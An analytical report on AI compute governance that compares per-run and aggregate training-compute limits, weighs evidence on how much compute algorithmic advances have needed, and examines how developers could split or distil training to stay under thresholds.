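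OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep their agents. The question was hypothetical, but their answers suggest that they see agents as a substitute for a substantial share of both.

People still make most of the important choices. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, divides the necessary skills into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying, and finds clearer evidence of rapid improvement in engineering than in research taste. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up only a minimal part of what agents wrote between January and August. In interviews described by The Rundown AI, researchers also complained about agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent,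 had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that the division of labour between people and agents is already changing.

It is less clear how much all this speeds up AI progress. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share of the increase falls below half after allowing for the extra compute Anthropic gave its researchers, because an idea is of little use until someone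 can test it.

### What a per-run limit leaves untouched

A limit of 10^24 FLOP per run would allow the small test, the ablations, the search for good settings and every size in the table above. Developers couldn't test or use a method in a model trained with 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but they could still forecast the result. If extrapolation over a factor of a thousand worked as well as it did for GPT-4, experiments at the limit would show roughly what a run of 10^27 FLOP could achieve, although nobody could check the forecast by doing such a run.

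The limit would not restrict the agents either, because running a finished model is not a training run. Developers could keep using the best models they had when the limit began, including any trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. They would go without the stronger agents that larger runs would have produced, except where better methods achieved the same gains.

A limit on single runs might increase the number of experiments. If a rule had stopped all of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024, the company could have used the $500 million saved to raise its other R&D compute spending by 11%. But in the longer term, a company with no better models to sell might attract less investment and buy fewer chips.

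Researchers can quickly move chips to other models when one class of model is restricted, as they did at OpenAI in August 2026. The company limited Astra, its most advanced class of model, to more secure computing environments after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the decline because those models already used far more chips. Total allocation for reinforcement learning therefore fell by only about 2%. These figures cover only one week, and OpenAI restricted a class of model rather than the size of a run, but a per-run limit would give researchers the same incentive to find other uses for their chips.

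## How much compute have past algorithmic advances needed?

Researchers developed many of the methods in today's language models with very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining advances that went into two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, either directly or through their predecessors. For each advance, Barnett estimated the total FLOP needed to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. Where the paper described the hardware, Barnett also recorded the combined top speed of the chips.

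These examples show the range. The last column assumes 10^15 FLOP/s per H100.

| Advance | Purpose | Total FLOP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of nearly all current language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| Tensor parallelism (2019) | Divides the work of each layer among chips | 7.0 × 10^22 | 64 |
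| PTD-P (2021) | Combines several ways of dividing training among chips | Negligible | 479 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance a model's size against its training data | 1.05 × 10^23 | Not reported |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a costly step in Transformers | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE (2024) | Uses only part of the model for each token | 1.2 × 10^23 | Not reported |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | Not reported |

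Nine of the 36 advances (25%) needed negligible FLOP. Most of these nine do the same calculation as before but make better use of the chips. Because the results are mathematically identical, developers did not have to train a whole model to check that the model still worked. But the developers often needed many chips for short tests, as with PTD-P.

### What a cap would have blocked

Barnett calculated that about half of the advances would have fitted under a cap on total FLOP equal to the training compute of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. About half would also have fitted under a cap of 8 H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

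Of the 36 projects on the full list, 21 each used less compute in total than GPT-2, which took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Twenty-four used less than 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for approving a run in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, and none reached the agreement's upper limit of 10^24. All 36 projects together used about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which the example developer with 100,000 H100s could do in just over ten hours.

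Barnett adds up the compute of every experiment in a paper, so the study's FLOP cap limits a whole project, although a figure caption describes it as a limit on training runs. A project cap of 10^22 FLOP would rule out a paper with 100 runs of 10^21 FLOP each, which total 10^23, but a per-run limit of 10^22 would allow every run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model in the Transformer paper took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. This is a little over half of the project's total. A true per-run limit would therefore have blocked even fewer advances than Barnett's figures suggest.

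By contrast, the figures understate how much an aggregate limit would constrain research, because they compare the cap with one project at a time. A company would have to fit all its projects under the cap, including those that fail.

The hardware cap would mostly have blocked methods for spreading training over many chips. Barnett found hardware figures for 23 of the 36 projects, and 14 of these needed no more than 8 H100-equivalents. Seven of the other nine were such methods, which a developer with only 8 H100s would hardly miss. The cap may look weaker than it would have been, because hardware figures are missing for 10 of the 12 projects that used more than 10^22 FLOP. But researchers under the cap could still run their chips for longer. Eight H100s at 40% of top speed can do about 10^23 FLOP in a year, enough for any one of 29 of the 36 projects if memory isn't an obstacle.

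### Rising requirements

Newer advances took more compute. Barnett found that, excluding projects with negligible FLOP, total FLOP per project grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the computing speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year (1.4 to 2.8). The computing speed a dollar buys improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth.

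If these trends continue to 2028, the median project will use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks that caps at these levels may slow algorithmic progress, even though developers used 10 to 100 times more to train leading models in 2025. In 2028, a cap of 10^24 FLOP on each project would block about half of the projects that use a significant amount of compute. A limit of the same size on each training run would block only the projects with a single run above it, presumably many fewer.

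It is also unclear how much of the growth was necessary. Projects with more hardware tended to use more FLOP, as one would expect if researchers simply used the chips they had.

### What the count leaves out

Papers mostly report the experiments that worked. Barnett calls the estimates a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, and suggests interviewing them to find out how much compute their failed experiments used. Even if the true total was 100 times the reported one, the developer with 100,000 H100s would need only 43 days to repeat all the work behind the 36 advances. The owner of 16 H100s would need more than 700 years.

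The study also leaves out much of the testing in larger models. Many papers introduce a method using small models, and others later show that it still works in large ones. This omission matters more for a per-run limit than failed experiments do, because researchers can spread failures over many small runs but need at least one large run to confirm that a method works in large models. But if the limit applies to everyone, a method only has to work up to the limit, because nobody can use it in larger runs.

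Closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also missing. They often work at the largest scales, and their unpublished methods may have needed more compute to develop.

Post-training, the work on a model after it has learned to predict text, is another gap. Barnett thought in 2025 that post-training experiments might need less compute, but expected this could change as developers spent more on reinforcement learning. The scale of these experiments now varies widely. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared post-training methods on small models for about $705. The experiments behind *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). On H100s at 40% of top speed, that would be about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than any of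 Barnett's 36 projects.

These omissions mostly cause the estimates to understate how much compute past research used, but the researchers also had little reason to save compute. Under a cap, they could use smaller models, stop unpromising runs earlier and look for advances that take little compute to develop, so Barnett does not treat the estimates as a lower bound on the compute the advances required.

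### Advances that pay off at scale

Barnett's count weights every advance equally, whether it saved a few percent of compute or most of it. To compare the value of advances, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance. A method is scale-independent if its gain is the same for runs of every size, and scale-dependent if its gain changes with the size of the run. In the formula L = E + K/C^γ from the previous section, a scale-independent method lowers K, while a scale-dependent one usually changes γ.

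Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the historical gain probably came from two scale-dependent changes. When they ablated a small Transformer, most of the newer components gave a gain of less than 2x. The gains also overlapped. The separate gains from every change between the LSTM (an older design) and a modern Transformer multiply to 21.7x, but all the changes together gave only 7.9x.

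They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and fitted a curve to each:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

To match the loss of a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs a multiple of C that grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. That advantage was 7.9-fold at the highest loss compared and 29-fold at a lower one.

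The researchers extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models of 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain. The other scale-dependent change, adopting the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, gives a further 3.7-fold gain, and all the scale-independent changes together give 2.6-fold. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, with the two scale-dependent changes accounting for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. In very small runs, the total gain is below 100-fold, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes the researchers did not test.

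This is a long extrapolation from small experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version for extending its results by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25%, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Another version of the test gave an even wider range. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain each time.

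Ho and colleagues found the opposite in their historical data. They let the scaling exponents change over time, but those changes contributed little to measured progress. However, newer models also tended to be larger, so it is hard to tell from such data whether a gain came from a later date or a bigger run. Gundlach and colleagues' controlled experiments avoid this problem, which is a reason to give their result more weight despite its small scale.

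If they are right, much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas came from using a few old ideas in ever larger runs. They illustrate this with a series of Transformers that grow every year but otherwise stay the same. The series appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't improve at all when compared with other Transformers.

A per-run limit would stop this kind of progress immediately, even without any restriction on research. An aggregate limit might not, because a developer could put its whole allowance into one large run. As a rough estimate based on the exponents, if a future method improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, a developer limited to runs of 10^24 FLOP would get about a sixth of the advantage available at 10^26.

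### Progress at a fixed size

Some progress would continue under a per-run limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using public training methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 FLOP per run, better data gave a gain of 12 and better methods gave 3.7. These gains overlap, so together they came to only about 15. Researchers can test many data improvements by comparing small models trained on different datasets, so this work suits AI agents and doesn't need very large runs.

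Patel and Han expect the gains from better data to shrink in larger models, which have the capacity to learn from worse data. They also think better methods helped mainly by making larger runs possible, because they kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. This benefit would be of little use to a developer who isn't allowed to do larger runs.

Other evidence suggests faster progress in small models. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Patel and Han measured progress by benchmark scores instead, and it isn't clear which measure better predicts what would happen under a limit. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would also allow runs 100,000 times larger than Patel and Han's 10^19 FLOP runs, so slow progress at their scale would not prove that progress would be slow at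 10^24.

### Finding scale-dependent advances in small runs

An advance that helps mainly in large runs can take little compute to discover. The Transformer is the most important scale-dependent advance in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, and it is among the advances on Barnett's list that needed the least compute. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it already had a gain of 20 to 50 in the translation experiments of its original paper. The whole project would take less than two hours on 16 H100s.

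Small tests can also predict how much a method's advantage will grow. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeekMoE, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. The researchers trained more than 300 models at Ant Group and found that the gain in compute efficiency over ordinary models increased with compute. Their formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain for one design at 10^22 FLOP. To test this, they trained a model of that design with 0.85 billion active parameters and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The two performed about equally well, as predicted. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the runs took about 5 × 10^21 and 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, both far below a limit of 10^24.

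This result also suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understate the importance of scale, because they assumed a constant gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models.

Researchers limited to small models would more easily miss other methods. Sanderson and colleagues tested two ways of simplifying attention, the step in which a Transformer relates tokens to one another. In a model with about 50 million parameters, both wasted compute, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52. With 110 million parameters, they roughly broke even, at 0.93 and 0.96. A researcher who saw only the first result would probably have dropped both. The two model sizes are too close to show whether the methods help at larger scales, though Sanderson and colleagues cite other work that found larger gains from one of them, sparse attention. They also tested three methods whose gains supposedly don't depend on scale. Combined, these gave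 a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one, so their value may depend on scale too.

In reinforcement learning, methods that look better in small runs can turn out worse in large ones, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The researchers describe a model's success rate, r, with an S-shaped curve:

r = r₀ + (A − r₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here r₀ is the starting success rate, A is the highest rate the method can reach, B controls how quickly it improves, and C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain. In an invented example, two methods both start at zero and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway there after 1 unit of compute. The second has a ceiling of 70% but needs 3 units to get halfway. After 1 unit, the first method's success rate is 30% and the second's is 17.5%. After 100 units, the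 second is ahead, with 68% against 59%. The researchers found that they could often identify the better method early by fitting this curve to the first part of training instead of just comparing scores.

A per-run limit would therefore cause developers to miss some advances, but probably not most of those that work below the limit. An aggregate limit would instead let a developer run a few large tests to find methods they would miss with small runs, but they would have to give up many small experiments.

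### Whether a per-run limit needs research restrictions

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, argues that a limit on run size would work better than earlier estimates implied. Because of scale-dependence, algorithmic progress would slow once runs stopped growing, which weakens the case for governments to ban research itself.

Barnett is more pessimistic in *The Closing Window*, arguing that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The disagreement is largely about what developers could still discover below the limit. Past scale-dependent advances don't settle this, because developers already use them and would keep whatever advantage they give at the permitted size. Better data and post-training could also keep improving small models. Forethought acknowledges there is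 no conclusive evidence on how far gains from reinforcement learning depend on scale.

Scale-dependence may make research bans less necessary under a per-run limit, but it makes them harder to enforce when runs keep growing. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM in a large enough run, so researchers would need less skill to notice that they had found something important. An aggregate limit that lets compute grow slowly could therefore make bans harder to enforce, unless it also limits the size of each run.

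## Can training be divided to stay under a per-run limit?

A per-run limit needs a definition of a run, and training has no natural beginning or end. If a rule counts each training session separately, a developer can stay below almost any limit by splitting the same work into several sessions. Regulators can prevent most of this by adding up all the compute used to train a model, but that total still leaves out separate experiments the developer runs to learn how to build a better model.

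### Why a run has no natural boundary

Training adjusts a model's parameters in a long series of small steps. Developers save the parameters at intervals so they can resume after a hardware failure, and a model resumed from a saved copy ends up much the same as one trained without a break. Whether the pause divides one run into two depends on how a run is defined.

After pretraining, developers add reinforcement learning, release the model, and train it further for the next version. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, points out that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one. Developers can also train several copies at once and average them, or train a new model on an old one's output.

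The European Commission acknowledges in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that such methods make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It therefore treats everything a company does to its own model after the large pretraining run starts as part of that model's lifecycle.

### Four ways to need less training compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four methods that can give a developer a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. The paper covers laws that require reports and safety tests, mainly Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act, but a ban on large runs would face the same problems.

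| Method | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of an existing model | A detectable improvement from about 15% more compute | Count further training once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reuse of a model as a teacher | Up to about 10 times less compute | Cover every student of a teacher above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expansion of a smaller model | 20 to 76% less compute | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth |
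| More compute per request | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more per request | Convert the extra compute into training compute and add it |

A developer could train a model using just less compute than the threshold, then train it further with another amount below the threshold. Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether the two amounts should be added. Counting every small modification would be impractical, because fine-tuning is very common and usually takes less than 1% of the original compute. By the end of 2024, one website alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

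Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the smallest amount of further training that reliably improves a model. They took a 2% fall in loss as the smallest change that stands out from random variation. With a scaling exponent of 0.15, this requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, or 14.4% more, which they rounded to 15%. All later training counts towards the 15%, so a developer gains nothing by doing it in instalments.

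This calculation assumes that further training is about as productive as the original training, but sometimes it is much more productive. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved a language model using 0.1 to 1% of its pretraining compute. Erben and colleagues describe a small model whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after about 2% more training. Neither would count under the 15% rule, so the rule could allow large gains in capability from very little extra compute.

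In distillation, a new "student" model learns from the output of an existing "teacher". Two related methods in reinforcement learning use earlier systems to train new ones faster. The estimated tenfold saving in compute is an upper figure. It rests partly on students that were about a tenth of their teacher's size, and a smaller model doesn't always match its teacher. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. For one of the reinforcement learning methods, the saving was 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier system but only 2 to 5 times for surpassing it, which is what a developer trying to advance the state of the art needs to do.

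The first proposed fix would extend a law's duties to any student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, even if the company never released the teacher. This would suit a reporting law. Under a ban, the largest legal teachers would be models trained before it took effect, and regulators would have to decide whether developers may still use them to train students. If so, the first small models trained under the ban would benefit from far more compute than the limit allows.

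A developer can also expand a small trained model by adding untrained parameters and continuing training. This takes less compute than training the larger model from scratch. The saving was 76% for an image model and about 20 to 60% for the language models that Pistillo and Villalobos cite. They suggest lowering the US threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 FLOP or, more cautiously, to 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

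Adding up the compute of both stages would stop a developer from hiding the first one, but the expanded model would still need less compute in total than one trained from scratch. The same is true of any efficient training method. A regulator who lowered the threshold for expansion would have little reason not to lower it for a better dataset or design, and would soon need a separate threshold for every method.

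Using more compute when a model answers requests can partly replace training compute, as it did for the small model Qwen3-4B. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. Beyond that, the benefit usually levels off, except in mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. Under their proposed fix, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the normal compute per request would count as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

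They doubt that many companies would use this method to avoid a threshold, because it makes every answer more expensive. The added expense matters for a product with millions of users, but much less for a company that wants a few good ideas for its own research. AI research also consists largely of mathematics and coding, for which the method works best.

These estimates are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos note that they come from experiments not designed to measure such savings, and most of the experiments used models that are now several years old. Multiplying the four savings together would also be unsafe because the methods may overlap.

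### Models trained in separate parts

Developers can train several models separately and then combine their parameters, for example by averaging them. If ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each are combined into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest part, 10^25 FLOP, rather than the total of 10^26, because combining models mostly brings together abilities that the parts already have. They acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute and suggest changing it if that happens.

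They would count the shared training once for models that specialise from a common starting point before merging, and add the separate training of each part. The European Commission has no exception for the ten-model case, so its general rule would include the compute that went into all the combined parameters, for a total of 10^26.

The total compute used to train the parts probably overstates how capable the merged model is, at least if the parts trained independently until the end. But if developers average the parts every few hundred steps, the parts influence one another throughout training, and the process becomes a single run in several places. Counting only the largest part would then greatly understate the run's compute.

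### Training at distant sites

Large companies already train across more than one data centre. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. They call training distributed when one organisation coordinates it, and decentralised when many contributors pool their chips without a central coordinator. One practical reason companies use several sites is that few places can supply enough electricity for the largest clusters.

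The main technical obstacle is communication. In the usual method, groups of chips train copies of the same model on different data and exchange their changes after every step. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets each group take many steps alone before the groups average their changes. If they average every 500 steps, they communicate about 500 times less often. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that DiLoCo combines what the groups have learned less accurately than the usual method does.

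Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single site. Newer methods may do better, such as the version that Google researchers present in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Dubey and colleagues, 2026). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model with 12 billion parameters trained this way across four US regions matched the quality of training in one data centre.

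Spreading a run across distant sites therefore doesn't reduce the total FLOP and may increase it. A rule that adds up all the compute used for one model applies equally to one site or twenty, though enforcing it would depend on whether inspectors could connect the parts of the run. A rule that counts by data centre or by cloud company can miss a large run split among several of them, because each handles only part of it. Kryś and colleagues call deliberately exploiting this gap "compute structuring", and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to splitting a payment to avoid rules against money laundering.

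Training runs that pool compute from many small contributors are a more distant problem for thresholds set near the compute used to train current leading models. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth as much as the largest runs overall. Decentralised runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up with the largest runs before 2030.

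The largest active training network Epoch AI found, Templar, achieved about 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, enough to reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 13 days. A limit that strict would therefore have to cover volunteers as well as large companies.

### Counting all the compute behind a model

The usual fix for split training runs is to count cumulative compute, including the compute used for the earlier models, synthetic data and later training that a model depends on. The EU AI Act already uses the word "cumulative", but it is hard to decide how far back to count.

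The European Commission starts from the broad principle that companies should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including any training that changes the model's parameters. If a company uses another model to generate private training data, it must also count the compute used to generate examples it discards. A company that generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten counts the compute for all 100.

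Generating data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system from 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, according to Erben and colleagues, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the compute used to update parameters would have missed more than 99% of the total.

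The Commission also lists compute that companies may leave out:

- the training of a teacher model used in distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- tests that only measure a model
- experiments that help only by teaching people something

The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission expects to revise the list as methods change. Before the Commission published them, Caputo doubted that the law's wording could cover reasoning models unless regulators stretched "cumulative compute" quite far. The guidelines cover the reinforcement learning that produces such models, but not the compute the models later use to answer customers.

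Under a different rule, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission chose a relative threshold because changing a large model takes more compute than making a similar change to a small one. It expected few modifications to reach this threshold in 2025.

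This rule avoids burdening thousands of small developers, but it leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. But the second company added only 22% of the original compute, so it would normally not count as the provider of the new model, and the first company isn't responsible for the second company's training. If the first company had done the extra training itself, the model would have crossed the threshold.

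Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes a more thorough count in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would trace a "compute causal graph" of every computation that could have changed a given output if its result had been different. The count includes data preparation, training and fine-tuning. If an input came from another AI model, the count also includes the compute behind that model, and continues back in this way until it reaches a point where a person significantly changed the input. Where it is unclear whether a computation had an effect, Aguirre would assume that it did.

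Aguirre's count therefore includes the training of a distilled model's teacher, which the Commission leaves out. He proposes limiting this total to 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which an AI system runs to 10^20 FLOP/s. The second limit, which matches Executive Order 14110's threshold for clusters, partly addresses the problem of models that use more compute per request.

### A project of 10^26 FLOP in ten runs

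Suppose a company's project takes 10^26 FLOP in total, and no single training run exceeds 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The company first trains a teacher model in six successive runs. The teacher then generates private data, which takes 10^25 FLOP but isn't a training run. Finally, the company trains a student model on this data in four runs. This table shows what each rule would count for the model at each stage.

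| Stage | Largest single run | Commission's count | Aguirre's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher after its first run | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Teacher after six runs | 9 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| Student after its first run | 9 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Student after four runs | 9 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

Under a rule that counts each run separately, no run exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold. By the Commission's count, the teacher crosses it during its second run, and the student crosses it during its first because the count includes the private data. Aguirre's count also includes the 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP used for the teacher, which brings the finished student's total to the full 10^26 FLOP.

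Dividing the work would not reduce the compute the company in the example needs, and it would add little time, since training would take about 29 days either way. A ban that counted each run separately would therefore barely restrict a determined developer. If the ban instead counted all the compute used to train a model, the company could still do each of the ten runs, but it could not combine them into one model whose total exceeded the limit.

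### Experiments that belong to no model

Now suppose the same developer runs a thousand separate experiments of 10^22 FLOP each. Together they use 10^25 FLOP and take less than three days. Each one trains a small model from scratch, and the developer deletes all the models afterwards. But from the results, the developer learns a training method that needs half as much compute. Its next model, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, performs as well as one that would previously have taken 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

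The new model used no parameters or data from the experiments. Its cumulative compute is 9 × 10^24 under the Commission's rules, which exclude exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. Erben and colleagues also recommend excluding such experiments because they advance the field in general. Aguirre's count excludes trials that people reject on their own judgment. All three are sensible ways to describe the compute behind one model, but none restricts the research that made the model better.

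Adding the experiments' compute to the next model's total would create new problems. If the method improves ten later models, a regulator could count the full 10^25 FLOP toward each, bringing the counted total to 10^26 FLOP. Or the regulator could divide the 10^25 FLOP among the models, but it wouldn't know in advance how many there will be. Other companies might also read about the method and use it. Erben and colleagues find no reliable way to translate improvements from an outside source into a share of that source's compute. Their finding concerns auxiliary models, which have a more direct connection to the models they improve than an idea does.

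More chips allow more research that cumulative counting would not cover. Lee (2025) reports in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by December 2025. Lee points out that bigger data centres allow more experiments as well as larger runs. Cumulative counting would limit how much of this capacity could go into one model, but it would not limit research on how to train the next one.

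AI agents complicate the exemption for experiments. The Commission's version exempts compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", and Aguirre's depends on human judgment. If an agent designs the thousand experiments, reads the results and writes the training code for the next model, neither exemption clearly applies. Taken literally, Aguirre's definition would include the compute used for all the experiments and for training the agent. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP could then have a counted total of more than 10^26 because of the agent that designed it.

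A company might avoid this by having a person revise the agent's plan. Regulators would then have to judge whether each revision was significant, perhaps for thousands of decisions a week. If they took a strict view, most of the company's past research compute would count toward nearly every new model, and the per-run limit would start to work like an aggregate one. An aggregate limit would count each experiment once, when it ran, so nobody would need to trace how its results were used later.

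## How far would a limit on total compute slow research?

A limit on total compute would reduce both experiments and the use of AI systems that help design and run them, because both need the same chips. Suppose the example developer could keep only 10,000 of its 100,000 H100s. If it divided them between uses as before, it could do a tenth as many experiments of a given size and run a tenth as many copies of its AI researchers. Doing more of one would mean doing less of the other, and training a better successor would take chips from both. How much this would slow research depends largely on whether more thinking can make up for running fewer experiments.

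### Compute and labour as inputs

Economists often use a formula to relate the inputs of production to its output. For AI research, the inputs are the compute available for experiments, K, and the labour of researchers, L, whether people or AI systems supply it. The output, Y, is the amount of effective research per year. A common choice is the Cobb-Douglas formula:

Y = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output depends on compute. If γ is 0.5, then 1% more compute raises output by about 0.5%. In this formula, enough extra labour can always make up for lost compute, although the amount needed may be enormous.

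A more general formula, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES), allows for a hard bottleneck:

Y = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by about σ%. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements, a fixed amount of compute caps output however much labour the company adds. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

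This table gives both inputs equal weight and sets today's compute (K), labour (L) and output (Y) to 1. With σ at 0.5, the CES formula then simplifies to Y = 2/(1/K + 1/L).

| Situation | K | L | Output, Cobb-Douglas | Output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI multiplies labour by 100 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| A limit then cuts experiment compute tenfold | 0.1 | 100 | 3.2 | 0.20 |
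| The limit also cuts AI labour tenfold | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

Under Cobb-Douglas, a hundredfold increase in labour from AI researchers makes research ten times faster than today, or about three times faster if experiment compute is also cut tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the same increase in labour only doubles the speed of research, and with the tenfold cut in compute, research is five times slower than today.

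Once AI systems do most of the research, an aggregate limit would reduce research labour as well as compute for experiments, because the AI researchers run on the restricted chips too. The last row is closer to this case. Cutting both inputs tenfold cuts output tenfold for any value of σ. The loss of labour matters a lot under Cobb-Douglas but hardly at all when σ is 0.5, because in that case the developer already had more researchers than it could use for its experiments.

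The last row probably overstates the loss of labour, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If effective labour grows only with the square root of the number of copies, a tenfold cut in copies reduces effective labour by a factor of 3.2. Under Cobb-Douglas, the whole cut would then slow research by a factor of about 5.6 instead of 10. This is still a larger slowdown than a company that relies on human researchers would face, because their labour doesn't depend on chips.

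### Estimates of the exponent

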